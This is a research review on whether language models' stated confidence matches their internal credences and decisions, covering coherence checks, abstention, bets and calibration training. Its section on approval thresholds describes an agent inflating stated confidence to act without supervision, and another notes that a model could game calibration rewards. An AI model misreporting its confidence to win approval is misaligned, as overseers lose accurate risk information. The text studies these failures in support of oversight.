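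A model might also give hedges its own meanings, such as always using "perhaps" to mean 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, measured by how rarely other samples contradicted them. They then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 within the same set of questions and 0.26 on a different set.

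Most models seemed to rank their phrases consistently, but much of this came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The phrases covered a narrow range of internal confidence, even though confidence in individual sentences ran from 0 to 1. By this measure, a reader can learn something from whether a model hedges but little from which hedge it chooses. A phrase whose meaning shifts between subjects is unreliable, but that doesn't mean the model chose it for its effect on the reader.

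Researchers trying to detect a performance can rely more on whether an internal measure changes than on its level. Suppose the decisiveness of a model's words falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when a critic is listening, while its internal confidence stays at 0.80. Rescaling the internal measure might turn 0.80 into 0.64 in both conversations, but it would still be the same in both. This is evidence of a performance only if the measure would respond to a real change of mind. Researchers would first have to show that it falls when the model reads a sound counterexample, and that altering what it measures changes the model's choices.

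## Whether stated probabilities are coherent and match decisions

Internal measures require access to a model's activations or token probabilities, which companies often withhold. But researchers can test any model by comparing its statements with one another and with its choices. Comparing statements with one another works even for questions about the future.

### Rules that probabilities should obey

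Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, such as the law that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%. Herrmann and Levinstein made coherence one of their standards for belief. Suppose a model's answer in one conversation gives a bill a 60% chance of passing, and its answer in another gives the bill a 60% chance of failing. Someone who trusted both numbers would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it fails. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so this person would spend $1.20 to get $1 back, losing 20 cents whether or not the bill passes.

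Another law concerns conditional probabilities. The probability of an event should equal the average of its probabilities under each possible condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. For a patient whose heart scan could be normal or abnormal,

P(disease) = P(disease | abnormal) × P(abnormal) + P(disease | normal) × P(normal)

Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of heart disease. It also gives a 30% chance that the patient's scan will be abnormal, an 80% chance of disease if the scan is abnormal, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The last three numbers imply that the chance of disease is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31, or 31%, which is 9 points below the 40% the model stated.

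Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into tests for models that forecast events. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's numbers in a simulated market. If the model gives a claim probability p and its negation probability q, then

violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

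This measure is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, the limit Paleka and colleagues set for passing. For 89% and 1%, it is 0.057, although both pairs miss 100% by 10 points. The second pair counts as worse because the same difference in percentage points changes the odds much more near 0% or 100%.

### How coherent models are

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probability judgements were often incoherent, breaking the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors. When models were asked repeatedly about the same event, their answers varied most for middling probabilities and least for very low or high ones, as people's answers do.

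Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini. The table shows the failure rates of o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, on five of the ten checks.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions made from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
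| A claim is no more probable than something it implies | 27% | 18% |
| P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B given A) | 41% | 66% |
| A probability equals the weighted average of its conditional probabilities | 47% | 45% |

The model failed about as often when a question was reworded without changing its meaning as when it was negated, and its stated probabilities shifted about as much. Its failures on negation may therefore have little to do with negation.

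Some of this movement could be random. Yamin and colleagues found that when newer models answered an identical prompt repeatedly, their stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 10 points. If o1-mini's answers varied that much, the sum of its probabilities for an event and its complement would have a standard deviation of about √2 × 10 = 14 points. Even with a steady credence of 50%, the model would give a sum at least 10 points away from 100% almost half the time. To separate random variation from real incoherence, a tester could ask each question several times and average the answers before adding them.

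Coherence is somewhat correlated with accuracy. Models that did better on the check for P(A and B) had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on prediction-market questions and −0.36 on news questions. Stronger models do better at both coherence and accuracy, which explains part of the relationship. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to fit particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent with those rules, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

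More recent models seldom contradict themselves outright. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions many times, using questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The leading models rarely gave incompatible answers, but models that researchers had trained further on a narrow task often did, including on questions about introspection and AI safety. Experiments on such models may therefore be a poor guide to what ordinary models believe.

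A model can avoid contradictions and still give numbers that don't fit together. Yamin and colleagues tested whether GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout follow the weighted-average rule. They withheld one fact about a patient, then asked how likely each possible value was and what each would imply. The models' violations were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best. Random variation probably contributed to these violations too. In the heart-scan example, independent errors of 10 points in each of the four stated numbers would produce a typical gap of 14 points, so a 9-point gap for one patient would not be unusual.

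### Why coherence is a poor test of sincerity

People give incoherent probabilities without meaning to deceive anyone. Zhu and Griffiths compare models to the *Bayesian Sampler*, a theory that people estimate a probability from a few remembered or imagined cases, then move the estimate towards 50% because so few cases are weak evidence.

An agent with coherent credences would report incoherent probabilities if it moved every credence toward 50% before stating it. Suppose it multiplies each credence by 0.8 and adds 10 points. Its credence in rain tomorrow is 60%, split evenly between rain with wind and rain without. It reports 58% for rain but 34% for rain with wind and 34% for rain without, which add up to 68%. This isn't performed confidence, because the agent applies the same cautious rule to every question and every listener. The negation check would also miss the problem, because the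 agent reports 58% for rain and 42% for no rain, which add up to 100%.

Credences can be incoherent too. Someone may sincerely hold two inconsistent beliefs because they have never compared them. Yamin and colleagues make a similar point, and found that models whose stated probabilities matched their decisions well didn't necessarily do well on the weighted-average rule.

Coherent statements can be empty or insincere. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that says 50% to everything passes the checks for negation, rewording and weighted averages. A model that adapts its stated confidence to its audience can also pass. In the example of the 100 questions, suppose the model in the expert role gives an answer a 90% chance of being right and a 10% chance of being wrong, then tells the critic 62% and 38%. Each pair adds up to 100%, but the two pairs can't both match the same credence. A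 coherence check can detect performed confidence only if it compares statements made to different listeners. The rewording check can easily be adapted to do this by keeping the wording the same and changing who is asking.

### Comparing reports with decisions

Yamin and colleagues gave models short descriptions of patients who might have structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or infant colic. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it received the same description and decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The conversations were separate so that the stated probability couldn't influence the decision. Experimenters can't separate the two answers this way with people, who remember what they have just said.

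The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one set to reason as little as possible and the other at length. Each model assessed 200 patients per condition, and assessed each patient five times. The two tests below apply to any agent that tends to choose the option it expects to turn out best, even if its choices are partly random.

#### Whether the choice adds information

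The first test checks Yamin and colleagues' condition that a stated probability must contain everything the model used to judge the outcome. Among patients to whom the model gave the same probability, those it diagnosed should then be no more likely to be ill than those it didn't. In symbols,

I(A; θ | p) = 0

Here A is the choice, θ is whether the patient is ill, and p is the stated probability. The left-hand side is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much learning the choice reduces uncertainty about whether the patient is ill for someone who already knows the stated probability.

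All 16 combinations of model and condition failed this test, with values clearly above zero. To see how much the failures mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained one predictor of illness on the stated probability alone and another on both the probability and the choice, then compared their mean squared errors. For instance, in the earlier kidney example, a model gave all 100 patients a 30% chance of disease, but 44% of those it tested were ill and only 16% of the others. Using the stated probability alone, the mean squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Using the choice as well, it is the average of 0.44 × 0.56 and 0.16 × 0.84, or 0.19, which is 9% lower.

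The table shows the improvement from adding the real models' choices. Negative numbers mean that the choice made predictions slightly worse.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
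| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 cases, including all four for heart disease. For the stronger models, the choice usually added little information beyond the stated probability.

Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities to match how often patients were really ill, but this didn't help. The conditional mutual information rose in 15 of the 16 cases, perhaps because their method can lose information by giving different stated probabilities the same corrected value.

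#### Whether choices follow the report

The second test checks the other condition, that choices move with the stated probability. As the probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. With two actions, this just means diagnosing more often. With three it is more complicated, because a sensible model might defer most often at middling probabilities. In symbols, the sum

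m(p) = Σ q_a(p) × d_a

must not fall as p rises. Here q_a(p) is how often the model chooses action a when it states probability p, and d_a is how much more that action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy.

The researchers don't know the values of d_a, so they search for any values that would make the choices consistent. Suppose a model chooses as follows:

| Stated probability | Rules out illness | Defers | Diagnoses illness | m(p) if d is 0, 0.5 and 1 |
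|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.500 |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.875 |

The sum rises by 0.375 at each step, so the model passes even though it defers more and then less. Yamin and colleagues report the smallest change between steps, using the values of d_a that make it as large as possible. A positive number is a clear pass, and a negative one means no set of preferences fits the choices.

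The result was clearly positive in 9 of the 16 cases. Six more were consistent with choices that never moved in the wrong direction but might not have moved at every step. The remaining case, Llama 4 Scout on fever, failed with a score of −0.011. Results were weakest for diabetes, where no model had a clearly positive result.

Passing one test is little evidence that a model will pass the other. For crying babies, Llama 4 Scout had the highest score of all on the second test, 0.266, but also the highest conditional mutual information, 0.42. Its choices followed its stated probabilities closely, but they also contained a lot of information that those probabilities lacked.

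#### What the results say about sincerity

A sincere model can fail the first test if its stated numbers are noisy. Suppose a model has accurate credences of 70% for 50 patients and 50% for another 50, but by chance states 60% for all of them. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the patients for whom its credence is above 60%. Of those it diagnoses, 35 are ill, compared with 25 of the rest, so its decisions help predict illness even when its stated probabilities are known. Using the decisions as well reduces the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.24 to 0.23, or about 4%. This is close to the average reductions for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and the 10-point errors in this example are about as large as the variation in those models' repeated answers.

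Noise is a less convincing explanation for the largest failures. To produce DeepSeek R1's 22% improvement on heart disease, the errors in this example would have to be about 23 points, which is three times the standard deviation of the model's repeated answers for that condition.

Asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations may add to the mismatch, because a model can reason differently in each and reach a different credence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, stated probabilities generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning. The paper also applied the first test to a belief inferred from many outputs. For capable models, the choices then usually added little information about the outcome beyond that belief. This supports the idea that much of the failure comes from relying on a single noisy number, though the models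 and most of the tasks were different.

Failing the first test could also reflect preferences. Yamin and colleagues assume that the value of an action depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. But a model might be more willing to diagnose older patients because it considers a missed illness worse for them. If its stated probabilities didn't take full account of age, its choices would contain extra information about who was ill, even though it was acting on a preference. The researchers acknowledge that observing choices can't distinguish such a preference from a belief, and they count it as part of the belief. Without some restriction on preferences, the tests would be useless, because any pattern of choices could be explained as a preference for making exactly those choices.

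Yamin and colleagues prove that their two conditions are all that anyone can test from reports, choices and outcomes without assumptions about the agent's preferences. They concede that meeting both conditions wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. The experiment had only one kind of listener, so it doesn't show whether a model's reports fail to match its decisions when there is an incentive to impress someone.

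### Declining to answer

A model also makes a decision when it chooses whether to answer a question at all. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, studied this decision in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The experiment had four phases:

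1. The models answered every question. The researchers recorded the token probability of each answer, adjusted to match how often such answers were right. In a separate prompt, the model rated its answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The models saw the questions again with a fifth option, which they were to choose if no answer was clearly correct.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations while it chose among the five options.
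4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its token probability from the first phase predicted which ones. A 10-point increase in this probability lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when it was about 77%. The effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. But the abstentions were not very selective, since skipping more than half the questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on those it answered from 63.7% to only 69.1%.

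#### Stated confidence and abstention

The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, but it predicted abstention about as well as token probability did. The table uses *pseudo-R²*, a measure of how well a statistical model predicts yes-or-no decisions, where 0 means no better than using the overall rate. All the figures account for the question's difficulty, content and available sources.

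| Model | AUROC for right answers: stated confidence | AUROC for right answers: token probability | Pseudo-R² for abstention: stated confidence | Pseudo-R² for abstention: token probability | Pseudo-R² for abstention: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.175 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
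| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

For every model, the two measures together predicted abstention better than either alone. The same was true in the fourth phase, although stated confidence added almost nothing for DeepSeek. This supports the self-evaluation view, because a rating that was just a stock phrase shouldn't help predict a choice the model makes in another conversation. But the rating and the choice might both depend on some feature of the question that the researchers didn't control for, since their summary of each question's content captured only 23% of the variation among questions.

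Stated confidence and token probability didn't account for everything that influenced Gemma's choice to abstain. After the researchers controlled for both, Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase still predicted its later abstentions well, with an AUROC of 0.77. But a probe's estimate of whether the answer was right added nothing to the two measures, with an AUROC of 0.51, so the remaining influence doesn't seem to have been hidden knowledge of which answers were wrong. In Yamin and colleagues' heart-disease task, by contrast, the models' choices revealed more about the outcome than their reports did.

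#### Steering and thresholds

Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of steering's effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how much confidence Gemma required before answering.

The experiment shows that the steered direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in an answer. The researchers found the direction by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions on which that preference was weak, so it may represent an inclination to answer. The 67% figure has a similar problem, because the researchers measured the shift in confidence from the token probabilities of the five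 options, which also determine the option the model picks. A direction derived from the first phase, before abstaining was possible, would be a better test.

The fourth phase showed that models with the same confidence can make different decisions. A model that is 80% confident and follows the instruction exactly should be equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold is 80%. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to do either at a threshold of 46%, Gemma at 53.5%, Qwen at 67.1% and DeepSeek at 75.7%, so all four abstained more than the instruction required. Gemma hardly ever abstained under the prompt written for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain most reliably when the threshold was 100%.

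A model's decision may not match its stated confidence because of the rule it uses to decide. If GPT-4o said it was 80% sure but abstained when told to answer above 50%, it might have meant the 80% and been more cautious than instructed. To judge whether the model was sincere, a tester would have to learn how it usually turns confidence into choices, then check whether this changes with the listener.

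### Bets

Bets make the link between confidence and choice more precise, because the odds determine how confident a bettor needs to be. A bet that wins r points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't has an expected gain of

p × r − (1 − p)

A bet at odds of r to 1 has a positive expected value when the probability of winning, p, is above 1 / (r + 1). At odds of 2 to 1, for example, the bet is worth taking if the probability is above 33.3%. A model that gives an event a 60% chance and turns down a 2 to 1 bet on it is either unusually averse to losing or not acting on the 60%.

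*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested nine models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on bets about whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and how social science experiments would turn out. The researchers set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which made the bets worth taking at probabilities above 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%, respectively. They also presented each bet in two other forms. In one, they gave the model the required probability directly. In the other, they told it that missing a real case was r times as bad as a false alarm. An agent that only wants the best expected result should make the same decision in all three forms.

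The strongest models switched decisions near the required probability, measured on a scale that the researchers had fixed using the models' own stated probabilities, so their bets broadly matched what they said. Using data from two forms of the decision, the researchers could also predict these models' choices in the third with an AUROC close to 1. Weaker models often required a higher probability to bet than to make the same decision in another form. The researchers note that this could be risk aversion, which would be a difference in preferences rather than beliefs.

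An earlier study, by Pal and colleagues in 2025, tested whether models bet on events in the direction of their stated beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* cites it as evidence that models' beliefs and actions are inconsistent. This less favourable result may be due partly to the models tested, since the newer experiment found much more inconsistency in weak models than in strong ones.

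These bets concerned events in the world, and there is much less evidence about bets on a model's own answers. The closest case is the test in the previous section, in which small Qwen2.5 models could answer for points or pass, and often passed despite stating at least 90% confidence. Either they didn't act on their stated confidence or they weighted lost points much more heavily than the scoring did. Offering each question at several odds would help separate these explanations. A model that only overweights losses should still accept a bet once the odds are good enough, and should accept worse odds when its stated confidence is higher. If a model stated higher confidence to an admiring user but accepted bets at the same odds as before, the increase probably wouldn't reflect a change in what it believed.

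## Scoring rules in prompts and in training

A tester can infer what a model believes from the bets it chooses, or can reward the statement itself so that an honest report earns more than one made for show. Political scientists have tried such rewards with people. In American surveys, supporters of the two parties often disagree about plain facts, such as whether the deficit rose under a particular president. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered some respondents small payments for correct answers, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank sharply. It shrank further when they also paid people for admitting they didn't know. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, found that rewarding accuracy also narrowed the gap in what partisans said about the economy.

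Many respondents may have given answers that favored their party without believing them, then stopped when doing so cost them money. But payment might also have made people think harder and work out an answer they had never considered, in which case their beliefs changed as well as their reports. Or they might have given the answer they expected the researchers to mark as correct, without believing it. The gap that remains after payment could reflect sincere disagreement, or party loyalty that outweighs a small payment. The same doubts apply to models, and it is also unclear whether a model cares about the reward at all.

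### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a model has a credence p that its answer is right and states a confidence of r. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's report, so the expected score is lowest when r = p. With a credence of 60%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.24. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.33, a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations are barely penalized, and reporting 65% adds only 0.0025.

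Now suppose the model also earns a reward for sounding sure, equal to k times its stated confidence. Its expected reward is

kr − (r − p)² − p(1 − p)

This is highest when k − 2(r − p) = 0, so the best report is

r = p + k/2

with 0 and 1 as limits. If p = 0.6 and k = 0.4, the model does best by saying 80%. The exaggeration costs it 0.04 in accuracy and earns it an extra 0.08 for sounding sure.

If k depends on the listener, the result is performed confidence. For an answer with a credence of 70%, a model does best by saying 70% when k is zero, 90% when k is 0.4 and 62% when k is −0.16. These match the average confidence stated to the neutral user, in the expert role and to the critic in the 100-question example. The scoring rule is the same in all three cases, but it doesn't make the reports honest when k isn't zero.

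### When approval depends on the number

In practice, the reward for sounding sure may arrive all at once. A company might let a coding agent change its software without asking only if the agent states at least 90% confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that gains from such approval while a proper scoring rule judges its stated confidence. Under the Brier score, exaggerating up to the threshold pays whenever

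value of approval > (threshold − p)²

When p is 60% and the threshold is 90%, the agent exaggerates if approval is worth more than 0.09. When p is 50%, approval has to be worth more than 0.16. The agent therefore tells the truth about its worst prospects and exaggerates about those closer to the threshold.

An overseer who knows this can raise the threshold to compensate. Suppose approval is worth 0.09 and the overseer wants the agent to act alone only when its chance of success is at least 60%. If the threshold were 60%, the agent would exaggerate to reach it even when its real chance was as low as 30%. With a threshold of 90%, the agent raises its report to 90% whenever its real chance is between 60% and 90%. Below 60%, the scoring penalty for exaggerating that much is larger than the value of approval, so the agent doesn't do it. The overseer then makes the right decision every time, even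 though some of the reports are false. This stops working if approval is worth more than (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, because even a threshold of 100% then lets the agent act alone on some tasks where its chance of success is below 60%.

The trilemma in the paper's title is between choosing the most useful action, stating its real chance of success, and always acting without being overruled or supervised. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can fully achieve all three. With a fixed threshold, an agent can achieve any two. It can be honest and ask for permission, exaggerate and act alone, or honestly report high confidence in a safer but less useful action.

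The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- On some tasks, the most useful action has too low a chance of success for an honest report to win approval.
- The overseer fixes the approval rule in advance and can't see the agent's real chance of success, which the agent knows exactly.
- A strictly proper scoring rule judges every report, so only the real chance of success gets the best expected score.
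- Honesty means stating the right number on every single task.

Given these assumptions, the main proof is short. If the best action has a 60% chance of success and approval requires 90%, an agent that reports this honestly doesn't get approval. The paper's analysis of how much the agent exaggerates and how an overseer should respond is more useful.

The assumption about single tasks is essential. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have 85%, and approval requires 90%. An agent that says 90% every time always gets approval and has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but it hides which tasks are riskier.

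Detecting exaggeration also takes many results. By the paper's formula, about 150 are enough to detect a 20-point exaggeration with at most a 5% chance of each kind of error. Halving the exaggeration quadruples the number needed, so a 10-point exaggeration takes about 600.

Lovén and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on 100 tasks. They generated up to 32 answers per task and selected the one with the highest combined score for accuracy and approval. With no bonus for approval, choosing among 32 answers halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. A large bonus made the score 41% worse than with no bonus. With a threshold of 70%, about 66% of the selected reports on hard tasks were between 70% and 80%, compared with about 19% without selection.

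This confirms that selecting for approval produces exaggerated numbers, but the researchers did the selecting, with an answer key, so it doesn't show that a model would learn or decide to exaggerate. They had planned to use stated confidence, but in an earlier run the model said 100% in 93% of the selected answers and 95% in the rest, so they used average token probabilities instead.

One of the paper's two remedies is to have a separate model report the confidence. If that model earns nothing from approval, the Brier score again rewards it for reporting honestly. But it would need to know as much about the agent's chances of success as the agent does, which is hard to arrange if the relevant information is inside the agent.

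### Telling a model that it will be scored

The derivations assume that the reporter wants a good score. A person paid for accuracy probably does, but a prompt that mentions a scoring rule gives a model no reward. The prompt can therefore affect the model's stated confidence only if the model already cares about the score or has learned to act as though it did.

Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt saying that the answer would be scored by mean squared error (the Brier score). For both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1, answers to the two prompts differed about as much as repeated answers to the ordinary prompt did. For Llama 4 Scout, the differences between prompts were substantially larger.

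The lack of an effect in three of the four models could equally mean that they were already reporting their credences or that they ignored the scoring rule. Llama's stated confidence did change, but that doesn't show that it moved closer to Llama's credences, because merely rewording a prompt can also change a model's stated confidence.

The comparison could also miss a modest shift because it measures the typical size of the differences and ignores their direction. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, two independent answers to the same prompt will typically differ by √2 × 10 ≈ 14 points. If the scoring rule lowered every report by 5 points, the typical difference would rise only to √(200 + 25) = 15 points. Averaging the differences with their signs would reveal the shift much more clearly. With 200 patients and five repetitions, that average would vary randomly by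 only about half a point, if the answers vary independently.

In the paid surveys, payment narrowed the gap on questions where partisans had a reason to slant their answers. Nothing in the medical prompts encouraged exaggeration, so a reward for honesty had little to correct. A researcher could run a better test by adding the scoring rule to conversations with an admiring user and with a harsh critic, then checking whether the model's stated confidence differs less between the two.

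### Rewarding calibrated answers during training

Training on a score doesn't require the model to have any goals beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and the training procedure changes its weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers of reasoning models usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. If wrong answers and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average. Most popular benchmarks grade answers this way, so developers who compete on them have little reason to produce models that admit ignorance. The paper proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for errors to match. For a required confidence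 of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only above 90%. This rule discourages guessing but gives the model no reason to distinguish between 91% and 99% confidence.

Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to the usual reward, in a method they call *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

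reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01.

Because the same reward covers both the answer and the confidence, a model might gain by giving worse answers that are easier to be sure about. The Brier score alone would allow this, since a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. With the combined reward, an answer with probability p of being right and an honest report earns an average of

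p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the real chance that it is right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36.

Some proper scoring rules can favor deliberately wrong answers when combined with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, for example, is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a right answer also earns 1 point, an answer with an honest 50% confidence earns an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule avoids this problem if its values are bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough.

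#### Results on trained and new tasks

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which often left the answer uncertain. Then they tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. The separate classifier in the table is a second copy of the base model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

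| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward greatly improved the model's answers on the trained task, but its stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. RLCR gave nearly the same accuracy with much better calibration and discrimination. On other tasks, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 was the lowest of the four but still high.

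Lower stated confidence accounts for much of the improvement. On the trained task, the Brier score was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.21 with RLCR. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated 62.1% confidence in every answer would score 0.621 × 0.379 = 0.235, so most of the gain was possible without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The rest came from better discrimination between them, which is more interesting because it carried over to subjects outside the training.

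The readout view predicts this transfer. But the model could also have learned, from 20,000 questions with feedback, signs of a bad answer that apply in many subjects. The classifier had feedback on the same kind of questions and discriminated less well on other tasks. Damani and colleagues suggest that this may be because RLCR's model can use what it computes while solving a problem. They also suggest that reasoning about uncertainty helps, and that the model learns more robustly because its accuracy keeps changing during training.

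The RLCR reward improved calibration far more than an instruction to analyse uncertainty did. Prompting the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to do this analysis reduced its ECE on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

RLCR also made the model's stated confidence more coherent. When a model gives conflicting answers to the same question in different attempts, its confidence in them should total no more than 100%. With RLCR, the totals were close to 100% on the trained task. On other tasks they were often higher, though less so than with the right-or-wrong reward.

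A second model, trained on mathematics, improved less. RLCR reduced its ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but its AUROC on other subjects was only 0.60. Starting the training with 500 of DeepSeek-R1's analyses of uncertainty improved discrimination in both areas but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

### Scoring every number the model could have stated

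RLCR scores the one number that the model happens to state. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, score all the numbers it could have stated. When a model is about to write its confidence, it has a probability for each number from 0 to 100. If qᵢ is the probability of stating i%, and c is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

loss = Σ qᵢ × (c − i/100)²

For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "70". A model that says 50% half the time and 90% the other half also averages 70%, but its expected loss is 0.04 higher. The rule therefore discourages random variation as well as bias. Because it uses all 101 probabilities, it also gives a less noisy training signal than scoring a single sampled number.

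The method needs only right-or-wrong labels. Earlier methods gave the model a confidence figure to imitate, such as its success rate on similar questions, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3. Li and colleagues trained three models on questions like those in Damani and colleagues' main experiment and tested them on four other question sets. The last two columns average the published results for those four sets.

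| Model | ECE before, trained task | ECE after | ECE before, other tasks | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Training with the same proper scoring rule made Llama almost perfectly calibrated on the trained task but left Qwen badly calibrated on it. Honest reports score best in theory under such a rule, but training won't necessarily produce them.

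Li and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low" after training them only on numbers. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than they did without the training, which suggests that the training affected more than the habit of writing particular numbers. The result doesn't show that a model's words and numbers agree about individual answers, since each could be informative about different answers.

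The researchers take their results as a sign that stated confidence now matches the model's underlying uncertainty. But a model could score well on both ECE and AUROC by learning, as a probe does, which kinds of questions it usually gets wrong. On unfamiliar questions, trained confidence may mainly reflect how consistent the model's answers are, as Yax and colleagues found with probes.

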